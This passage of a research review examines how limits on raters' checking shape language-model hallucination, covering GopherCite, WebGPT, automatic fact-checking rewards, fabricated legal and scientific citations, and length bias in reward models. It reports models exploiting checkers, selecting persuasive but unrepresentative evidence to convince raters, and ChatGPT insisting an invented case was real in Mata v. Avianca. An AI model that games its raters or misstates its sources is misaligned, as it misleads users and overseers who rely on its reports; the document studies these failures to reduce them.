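| Sparrow, factual turns where it gave evidence | 57% | 68% (best of 2) | 78% (best of 8, with reinforcement learning) |

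GopherCite's results are the clearest. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, but the gains from selection are much larger than that. The raters may have contributed more than these gains show, because the imitation-only model had already learned from answers they approved.

Sparrow's gain looks smaller when the baseline is its starting model, before any training on ratings. When that model had to search on every turn, it gave supported and plausible answers 61% of the time. Sparrow reached 78% when it gave evidence, but it did so on only 84% of the turns where raters wanted some, so it gave supported and plausible answers on about 66% of those turns. Some of the turns without evidence were reasonable, such as refusals to give medical advice.

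WebGPT's comparison is weaker evidence about accuracy, because people may have preferred answers for other reasons. All versions used the same browser. People preferred the version trained with reinforcement learning to the imitation-only version 58% of the time, and the version that selected the best of 64 answers 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues did not test directly for hallucination because educated contractors still found subtle cases hard to spot, even with references and ten minutes per comparison.

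These comparisons show that feedback from raters with evidence improves a model that can search, but not how much worse the feedback would have been without the evidence. Measuring that would require training a second model on ratings made without the references.

Glaese and colleagues checked whether answers from Sparrow and its starting model, which could not search, were true. Some of the researchers read 100 conversations with each model and looked up the claims. They rated 63% of Sparrow's answers as fully true, compared with 44% of the starting model's. Sparrow could search and had also been trained on ratings, so the 19-point gain combines the effects of both.

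The researchers also used the ratings to decide when GopherCite should abstain. It had been trained always to answer, so they had it reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a fixed threshold on the reward model. When it attempted 70% of the short factual questions, more than 90% of its answers were supported and plausible. For every 100 questions, it gave about 7 bad answers instead of 20, but also 63 good ones instead of 80. On requests for explanations, the same policy would remove about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones per 100. The reward model could tell good answers from bad ones fairly well, but abstaining still removed some good answers.

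### Why "supported" is weaker than "true"

A claim is supported if the source gives a reader enough reason to accept it, but the source may be wrong, out of date or fictional. When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn the houses, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported.

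Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible. In a separate evaluation, raters who saw reference answers instead of the quotation judged only 22.4% truthful. So even if the first raters approved every truthful answer, they also approved false ones amounting to at least 36.9% of all answers. That is almost half of the false answers, so they detected at most about 52% of them.

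Raters' comments suggest that they knew some of these claims weren't literally true but thought the quotation supported them, which is what they had been asked to judge. Their ratings were therefore not simply careless. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA is designed to trick models.

Some true claims also have no convenient source. Few web pages explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting that claim would take a list of every president's occupations. Requiring a model to always provide a quotation can therefore favor a false claim with a good quotation over a true one without. GopherCite was truthful less often on TruthfulQA than its starting model without search, which scored 31.0%. This was partly because the starting model gave uninformative answers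 more often.

WebGPT did better on the same test. About 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Unlike GopherCite's raters, its contractors had to consider whether a source was trustworthy, and Nakano and colleagues think this helped, along with Bing's filtering. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the instructions mattered. WebGPT also chose some bad sources. For example, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought" when asked whether making a wish in a dream leads to success.

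A model can also mislead raters by choosing which evidence to show them. If ten studies find no effect and one finds an effect, the model can support a misleading answer with an exact quotation from the one study. A rater would need to know about the other ten to object. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly, and they expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable. Both teams suggest having a second model look for evidence against the answer, so that raters see more than one side.

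Giving raters sources changes what they need to check, but they still have to use judgment. It works well for facts found in a reliable encyclopedia, such as a capital city or a date, but less well when it is hard to decide which source to believe.

### Automatic fact-checkers as raters

Checking facts by hand is slow, even with the right article available. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, according to earlier research cited by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Their own method used no human ratings. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and other models split each biography into single claims and compared the claims with Wikipedia. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of biographies, treating the one with the larger share of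 supported claims as preferred. They repeated the procedure with questions about medical conditions.

The model had no access to Wikipedia during this process and answered from memory before and after training, so search could not explain any improvement. The experiments above had no condition in which only the rater has the document, and this setup comes close to one.

The researchers also tried a checker that used no outside evidence. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a language model, and scored the claim by how often the most common answer appeared. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on people and conditions left out of training.

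| Training | Biographies: correct and false claims per answer | Share false | Medical answers: correct and false claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 and 5.2 | 30% | 11.8 and 6.8 | 37% |
| Ordinary RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 and 6.4 | 25% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 36% |
| Checker using Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 | 11% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 22% |
| Checker using the model's own confidence | 11.3 and 2.1 | 15% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 30% |

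Compared with ordinary RLHF, the Wikipedia checker reduced the share of false claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers. This fits the view that raters' limits cause much of the hallucination that remains after RLHF. But the checker was better than ordinary raters at finding errors, and it also scored answers only on accuracy. In the earlier model of when guessing is rewarded, it raised both the detection rate and the penalty, so better detection may not explain the whole reduction.

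The confidence checker helps to separate these effects because it used only what a language model had learned. It still achieved about three-quarters of the Wikipedia checker's improvement over supervised fine-tuning in biographies, and a little under half in medical answers. Much of the gain in biographies therefore seems to have come from rewarding the model for stating what it was confident about. Outside evidence mattered more for medical questions. These shares come from one small model and could be quite different for others.

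The Wikipedia checker also improved Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, but by less. The share of false claims fell from 25% to 17% in biographies and from 36% to 32% in medical answers. This result is more relevant to a developer who wants to add fact-checking to a finished chatbot.

Tian and colleagues hired people to check whether the model had learned to raise its automatic score without becoming more accurate, as models can learn to do with human raters. They compared answers from an older model, Llama 1, with the relevant Wikipedia articles. Their checks confirmed that accuracy had improved, from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers, although the automatic score overstated the medical gain as 27 points instead of 18.

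### Checking answers during reinforcement learning

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers before training. Later methods check new answers as the model writes them. This lets training respond to the model's current errors, but also gives the model more chances to exploit the checker.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta to make claims that a checker could support with evidence from Google searches. The reward rose with the share of claims supported. When this was the only reward, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%. But an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, so the answers had become less helpful overall.

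For example, the model was asked early on who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and listed correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim had support, but the user learned almost nothing about Wildes.

The researchers fixed most of this by adding a reward for answers that an AI judge preferred to those of the original model. Support was still 68.1%, and the judge now preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. The researchers did not have people check these results because of the cost. A claim that the checker could not support may be true, so these figures do not directly measure how often the model makes false statements.

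*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler reward. An answer scores 0 if it contradicts web pages collected in advance and 1 otherwise. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39%. Wrong answers fell by 44% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 22% on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test. The score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, dropped by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a reward based on the share of supported claims. However, the researchers stopped training if any general ability fell by more than 10%, which limited the possible losses.

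Under this reward, "I don't know" scores as well as a correct answer because it contradicts nothing. The model keeps answering mainly because training penalises it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. On short questions, it learned to abstain more often, but when the researchers told it to make its best guess, it was about as accurate as before. So the training had changed when the model answered, not how much it knew. The checker also gives a score of 1 to false claims that the collected pages don't mention.

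*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both of these rewards as baselines for its own method. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead keeps ordinary preference pairs and labels each answer as factual or not, to correct cases where the preferred answer is not the accurate one.

The number of searches and the time they took were an obstacle at first. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two common checkers and found that computing a reward took about 52 searches with one and 33 with the other. Its own method uses a checklist prepared in advance and needs no searches during training. Chen and colleagues kept the searches but ran them in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

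It takes less work to train a reward model to predict whether an answer is correct without looking anything up, but the reward model then has gaps in its own knowledge. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on trivia questions. When the unfamiliar questions in the training data came only with correct answers, the reward model tended to score any answer to an unfamiliar question as correct, and when they came only with wrong answers, it tended to score any such answer as wrong. They found that overestimated scores do more harm than underestimated ones, and that language models trained with a reward model designed to avoid overestimates were more accurate. The benefit of giving a human rater evidence can therefore be lost if the reward model isn't given it too. GopherCite avoided this by giving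 its reward model the same quotation that the raters saw.

### How much better checking removed

The table compares the effects of the automatic checkers. "Error" means a false claim or wrong answer, except in the row for Chen and colleagues, where it means a claim that the checker could not support.

| Comparison | Fall in the error rate | Effect on helpfulness or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia checker instead of ordinary RLHF (Tian and colleagues) | 58% in biographies, 40% in medical answers | 10% fewer correct claims in biographies, 30% more in medical answers |
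| Wikipedia checker added after RLHF (Tian and colleagues) | 33% in biographies, 13% in medical answers | Little change in the number of correct claims |
| Search-based reward plus a helpfulness judge (Chen and colleagues) | 42% | 23% more supported claims, and answers slightly preferred |
| Penalty for any contradiction (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*) | 39% in long answers, 22–44% in short ones | Small drop in general answer quality, more abstentions |

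These counts leave out some losses. Tian and colleagues found that their models wrote in a plainer, less conversational style and sometimes gave the events of a person's life out of order.

Better checking removed between an eighth and three-fifths of errors, most often around 40%. That is a large effect for a single change in training, and it would be hard to explain if raters' judgments were irrelevant to hallucination. But the effect of checking alone was probably smaller, because the automatic checkers also gave accuracy more weight than ordinary raters do, and the confidence checker achieved much of the improvement without any evidence.

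These were research models with no more than 8 billion parameters. The percentages could be higher or lower for a commercial chatbot. It has more knowledge, so it may make fewer errors to begin with, and its developers also have to train it for many other purposes.

The remaining errors were most common where one would expect gaps in the model's knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of unsupported claims fell from 74% to 53% in biographies and from 40% to 21% on a broader set of questions about objects and concepts. Checking can only teach the model to leave out unsupported claims, not supply the missing knowledge, and the model still often included such claims.

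## Fabricated citations and court cases

Language models often invent references, such as research papers and court decisions that don't exist. A rater can check whether a paper or case exists without expertise, usually in a minute or two. A rater who approves an answer containing an invented reference therefore probably wasn't given enough time to check it.

### What a rater would have to spend

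Suppose two models each write a legal memo with 12 references, and a rater has to choose the better memo. At two minutes per lookup, checking all 24 references takes 48 minutes. WebGPT's contractors spent about ten minutes on a comparison, and a typical crowdworker in Hosking and colleagues' experiment spent less than three. Ten minutes is enough to check five references, with no time left to read the memos.

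A rater who picks those five references at random has about a 21% chance of checking a given fake. With the earlier penalty of 3 for a noticed error, that is too low to stop the model from supplying references it is very unsure of. The rater would have to check half of all the references, which takes 24 minutes, to make the model supply only those that are more likely real than not.

Spot checks are more likely to catch a memo with several fabricated citations than a memo with one. If three of a memo's 12 references are invented, a rater who looks up five at random has an 84% chance of finding at least one fake and could then reject the whole memo. If only one is invented, the chance falls to 42%.

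### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case of invented references is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. According to Judge Castel's order, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the reply with ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it gave general statements of law but cited no cases. When he asked it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", it made them up.

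Several people had a chance to catch the fake cases. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing on 1 March 2023, read it only for style. Schwartz knew of free websites for looking up decisions by citation. He searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he never told the court. Avianca's lawyers checked the citations and reported within two weeks that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the court had questioned them, and fined them and their firm $5,000.

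Avianca's lawyers needed no special knowledge to discover that the cases were missing, but they had a reason to check, because missing cases would help their client. A rater is more like LoDuca, who had a well-written document and no particular reason to doubt it. If some lawyers skip the lookup even though citing a fake case could damage their reputations, raters paid by the task will probably skip it more often.

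The case also suggests that people can miss a model's errors even when the model is not more capable than they are. Castel described the legal analysis in the invented *Varghese* decision as "gibberish". When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. An AI rater without a search tool could make the same mistake.

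### How common invented references have become

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026).

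Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Some entries record only a warning.

New cases have declined during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think the total is high, all things considered. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully. Late additions to the database could still raise the most recent figures.

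Scientific papers contain far more invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 111 million references with scholarly databases. Some titles could not be found even before language models came into wide use, because of obscure sources or formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In August, the share of invented references ranged from 0.21% on the biology site bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities.

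*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes an audit of biomedical papers that was published in *The Lancet*. The audit used a different rule, counting a reference as fabricated if its identifier did not match the work cited and its title did not appear in major databases. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Neither method proves that a language model produced a particular reference, and some of the references may come from companies that sell fake papers.

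Counts from individual fields also rose. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) applied a stricter test to computing education research, checking 464 suspicious references by hand and confirming that 30 were invented. At one conference, confirmed fakes rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. These studies cover little or none of the period in which court cases declined, so the two trends do not conflict.

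Experts also miss most of these fakes. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had untraceable references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Authors, reviewers and editors together removed only about 15%, so they did worse than the hurried rater with five lookups. Moderators of arXiv, a site for papers in physics, mathematics and computing, do not systematically check reference lists but still stopped about 21%, probably because papers with invented references tend to have other faults.

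Knowing a field probably makes citations easier to check, because an expert may notice an odd title without searching for it. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had previously published about 62% fewer papers than their counterparts on comparable papers. Larger teams also had fewer invented references. But familiar names can mislead experts too. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had on average published 69% more papers than researchers named in comparable genuine references.

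### Automatic lookups

Software can make some of these checks almost effortless, as it did for GopherCite's quotations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool for American court cases, offered by the nonprofit Free Law Project, that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its database. A rater with such a tool could spend the ten minutes reading the memos.

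Scientific references are harder to check automatically. Badalova and Mayr tested five programs on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had other problems, such as a wrong title or author.

| Program | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
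| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every program wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. If developers used one of these programs directly as the reward, with a penalty of 3 for each flagged reference and a score of 1 for each of the rest, these sound references would score below zero on average, so the model would do best by citing nothing. If a person confirmed each flag instead, using RefChecker would avoid only about a third of the lookups, because it flagged 68 of the 104 references.

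The test was small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problems. Some programs also had trouble extracting references from PDF files, which a developer could avoid by having the model list its references in a fixed format. But lookups may become less reliable over time. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of references to nonexistent works already have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a rater who searches for such a title will find a record of it.

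### Real references that do not support the claim

A model can also cite a real source for a claim that is not in it. Charlotin records ten fabricated cases in *Mata* and seven misrepresented ones. Looking up a misrepresented case would not reveal the error, because the case exists. As Hicks points out, someone has to read it carefully.

If a careful reading takes 15 minutes, checking the 12 references in one memo takes three hours, and checking both memos takes six. The rater also needs enough legal training to tell what the court decided. Other mistakes are even harder to find. A later court may have overturned a real decision, and the established services that track this require a paid subscription. A lawyer has to know the client's case to notice that a brief gives up a point unnecessarily.

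Legal research tools that search a database before answering are less likely to invent material, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those tools are now old, but errors still occur. In an appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer whose filing contained errors admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to lawyers, according to Vaquill.

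Hicks summarizes a more recent test in which the legal AI company Harvey examined whole briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These mistakes involved real cases. Zhao and colleagues believe that misused real references are also more common than invented ones in scientific papers, although there is no reliable way yet to count the misused ones.

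One would expect this pattern if errors persist where checking takes a lot of work. But it also fits the view that models lack knowledge, since describing a decision correctly takes more knowledge than naming it.

### Why models invent references to literature they have seen

Invented references are hard to explain with the theory that traces hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that published works usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Their theory should therefore give a low minimum error rate for references. The actual rate can be higher, and references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

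In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The more often other works had cited a paper, the more accurately the model reproduced its details. Accuracy began to rise noticeably at around 90 citations, but the model reproduced references almost word for word only above about 1,200.

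A paper can therefore appear dozens of times in the training text without the model learning its details. The time needed for checking would not produce this pattern by itself, because looking up a paper with 50 citations takes about as long as looking up one with 5,000. But the study covered only one model and one field, and citation counts are an imperfect measure of how often a paper appears in training data.

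The wording of a request may also cause a model to invent papers. Niimi told the model to give five papers in a fixed format with no explanation. In an earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi notes that this effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know". The model may have invented some of the 17 papers because of the prompt rather than poor memory.

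Schwartz's request had a more basic problem, because the decisions he wanted may not have existed. He asked for cases in which a bankruptcy had paused the Montreal Convention's deadline, and Avianca's lawyers replied that he had cited no existing decision that said so. If there were none, the only good answer was that the model knew of no such case. Even a perfect memory of every published case could not have supplied one, so how often real cases recur in the training text would have mattered little.

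Models differ greatly in how often they invent references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models whose hallucination rates ranged from 14% to 95%. Developers train on much of the same public text, so how often references appear in that text probably doesn't explain the whole range. Some models may remember references better or be more willing to leave one out.

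If raters looked up references often enough, feedback training could teach even a model with a poor memory to omit those it is unsure of. If invented references persist mainly because raters are not paid to check them, they should become rare once developers add automatic lookups to training, while misdescribed sources should remain common. The fall in court cases during 2026 fits that prediction, but it could also have happened because models searched for cases before citing them, even if raters' checking did not change.

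## Rewarding detail in long answers

A longer answer usually contains more false claims than a shorter one, yet a careful rater may be right to prefer it. If 95% of a model's claims are true, an answer with 10 claims contains 0.5 false claims on average and is entirely correct about 60% of the time, while an answer with 30 claims contains 1.5 and is entirely correct about 21% of the time. A rater sees the extra detail at once but would have to check all 30 claims to be sure of finding the false ones. A rater who checks five of the 30 at random finds nothing wrong 77% of the time, even if every check is accurate.

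These percentages assume that errors are independent, which is roughly true within a single answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a false claim made the next claim only slightly more likely to be false and had no significant effect on later ones. But some subjects are harder than others, so errors are concentrated in certain answers. If the model is 98% accurate on half of its subjects and 92% accurate on the rest, about 31% of its 30-claim answers are entirely correct, though the average number of false claims per answer is still 1.5.

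Even a rater who checks every claim has to decide how much an error matters. The longer answer has 28.5 true claims on average, and the shorter one has 9.5. If each true claim adds one point, the longer answer scores higher unless each false claim subtracts more than 19 points.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To compare answers of different lengths, researchers split each answer into single claims and check each claim against a source. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this for biographies, scoring each by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. In the paper's example, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10%, but both would score zero under a stricter method that fails any answer containing an error. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version.

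The score gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death. It also depends on the source used for checking. The automatic version can reject a true claim about a film in an actor's biography because the claim appears on the film's Wikipedia page and not on the actor's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that the automatic version agreed with human checkers on 70% of claims, compared with 89% for their own method, which also searches the web.

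A bigger problem for training is that the score ignores how much an answer says. One true sentence scores 100%. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, therefore use a measure called F1@K, which they take from a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues. If an answer makes $C$ claims and the source supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

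$P$ is precision, the share of claims that are supported. $R$ is recall, which rises with the number of supported claims until that number reaches $K$, which counts as a full answer. The table compares two hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Precision | Score if K = 20 | Score if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 claims, 24 supported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

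The answer with six unsupported claims beats the one with none when $K = 20$ but loses to it when $K = 10$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they test, so the same short, accurate answer loses points if the other models become wordier.

### Length in reward models

An ordinary reward model can easily learn to favor length, even though it does not count claims. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences. These were OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, upvotes on the technical question site Stack Exchange, and dialogues in which a program had generated both the better and the worse reply. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

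| Preferences | Preferred answer was the longer one | Average length before and after reinforcement learning | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | 56% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange upvotes | 60% | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| Generated dialogues | 63% | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. The results were equally close on the other two sets. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain this. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on the WebGPT questions, although it was longer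 than the answers from the model trained for length.

The WebGPT result is the most relevant to raters' limits, because its contractors had references to check. They chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most comparisons and relied heavily on a small number of easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won. The reward model therefore created much of the pressure towards longer answers by exaggerating a mild human preference. The same kind of exaggeration seems to happen with expressions of doubt.

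### More true claims and more false ones

Singhal and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did in *FLAME*, using Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 answers written by people, then had it write several answers to each of about 20,000 further prompts and grade them for how well they followed the instructions. They then trained it to write answers more like those it had graded higher. For another version, they added pairs of answers chosen for accuracy, using a checker with access to outside documents to measure the share of correct claims. The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer.

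| Test prompts | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reward for following instructions | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 true, 26.8 false | 24.6 true, 35.0 false | 23.7 true, 30.3 false |
| Factual requests from AlpacaEval | 16.7 true, 29.0 false | 22.9 true, 34.6 false | 23.1 true, 28.7 false |
| FAVA, a set of knowledge questions | 21.2 true, 25.8 false | 28.1 true, 26.8 false | 27.1 true, 23.3 false |

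The reward for following instructions increased the number of false claims on all three sets, but the share of added claims that were true varied widely. In biographies, the model added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so about 30% of the net addition was true. The figure was 53% for the AlpacaEval requests and 87% for FAVA. Precision fell on biographies and FAVA but rose on the AlpacaEval requests, so precision alone would not show the increase in false claims there.

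Adding the accuracy reward removed some of the false claims and kept most of the detail, without lowering the overall quality of the answers. An AI judge preferred the model trained with both rewards 51.7% of the time. The full FLAME method, which also changes the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, did even better on biographies, with 25.9 true claims and 28.5 false ones.

In FLAME, the model itself was the grader, so the paper does not directly show what human raters reward. Llama-2-Chat learned from human comparisons, and in Tian and colleagues' biography tests it also made more true claims and more false ones than a model with only supervised fine-tuning. The extra claims were mostly true, and the share of false ones fell. But the two models differed in more than their feedback.

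### Why the extra claims are less accurate

A model tends to begin with the claims it is most likely to get right, whereas the opening arithmetic treated every claim as equally likely to be true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at several lengths. About 94.5% of claims were supported in the 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in those of around 500 words. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the longer biographies contained nearly nine times as many unsupported claims.

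For example, GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he served as a chief justice from February 2010. The 200-word version added that he rose to that position in 2009, a claim the checker rejected.

The researchers tested three explanations for the drop in accuracy, and the results supported one of them, that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life, it was 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate than when it wrote 400 words on each. Early errors did not appear to cause later ones, since putting a false fact in the first sentence made the rest of the biography no less accurate. Writing after a long passage did not appear to explain the drop either, since accuracy in a section about someone's career hardly changed when the section before it grew from 100 words to over 400.

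Rewarding length does the most harm on subjects that pretraining covered poorly. A model can fill 500 words with true claims if it learned the subject well, but it has to guess if it learned little, and both answers get the reward.

### Correcting for length

The obvious remedy is to stop the reward model from favoring length, but this has proved difficult. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers in different styles. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the hard cases are those where the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. Even the best reward models struggled to do better than chance on these.

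Developers can balance the training data so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this for Stack Exchange questions, it produced shorter answers that AI judges preferred to the originals 57% of the time. On the WebGPT comparisons, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting the raters' choices.

Some corrections for length bias go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing the influence of length also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, failures more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on mathematics problems, where one can lengthen a solution without making it wrong. An older reward model favored wordy solutions, while some of the newest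 penalized them.

Another approach is to reward accuracy and detail separately. Chen and colleagues warn that a reward based only on the share of supported claims encourages models to say less. However, adding a reward for detail encourages them to pad their answers. The balance depends on the formula. The training method FactGRPO, for example, divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.909. An answer with 30 claims scores higher (0.935) if one is unsupported, but lower (0.903) if two are.

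*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested FactGRPO with a smaller training budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the AlpacaEval requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and answers became less detailed. A longer run might have done better, but the result suggests that improving precision and detail together is harder than the formula implies.

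### Preference or verification failure

A rater who chooses a long answer containing errors may prefer it despite the errors or may have failed to notice them. Only in the second case, a verification failure, would the rater switch to the shorter answer after learning of the errors. The distinction matters for the evaluator-advantage explanation because a rater who knew every fact could still prefer detail and so teach the model to add doubtful claims.

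Wu and Aji (2023) came fairly close to testing this in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write answers of about 50 and 100 words to 40 everyday questions, planted errors in some of the answers, and asked people to choose between pairs. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, where a higher number means that people chose that type of answer more often.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
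|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short, correct ones. Some of the errors were absurd, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The experts rated the answers with major errors well below short, correct ones, but they still preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short, correct one.

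The crowdworkers' choices look more like a failure to spot errors. When Wu and Aji asked them to rate accuracy separately, they gave short answers with major errors almost the same rating as short, correct ones. The experts' choices are harder to interpret. Even on accuracy alone, the experts rated long answers with one minor error above short, correct ones, so they may have missed the error or let the extra detail influence their judgment. The clearest sign of a preference for length came from GPT-4, which sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short, correct one even after pointing out the errors.

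In other studies, researchers told people about errors but did not compare long answers with short ones. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT replies and told them that one contained false information while the other admitted to not knowing. People preferred the false reply in 70% of 355 choices. These choices may not reflect a real preference, because the participants earned 50 cents and had no use for the answers. They also rated accuracy as more important than getting an answer that might be wrong.

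Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, found that among 560 participants, those who saw search results rated false answers as less accurate than those who did not, and thought less of the model overall. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI judges tools for searching the web and running code. Their choices agreed more often with the correct ones in many cases, though not all, so at least some bad choices come from poor checking.

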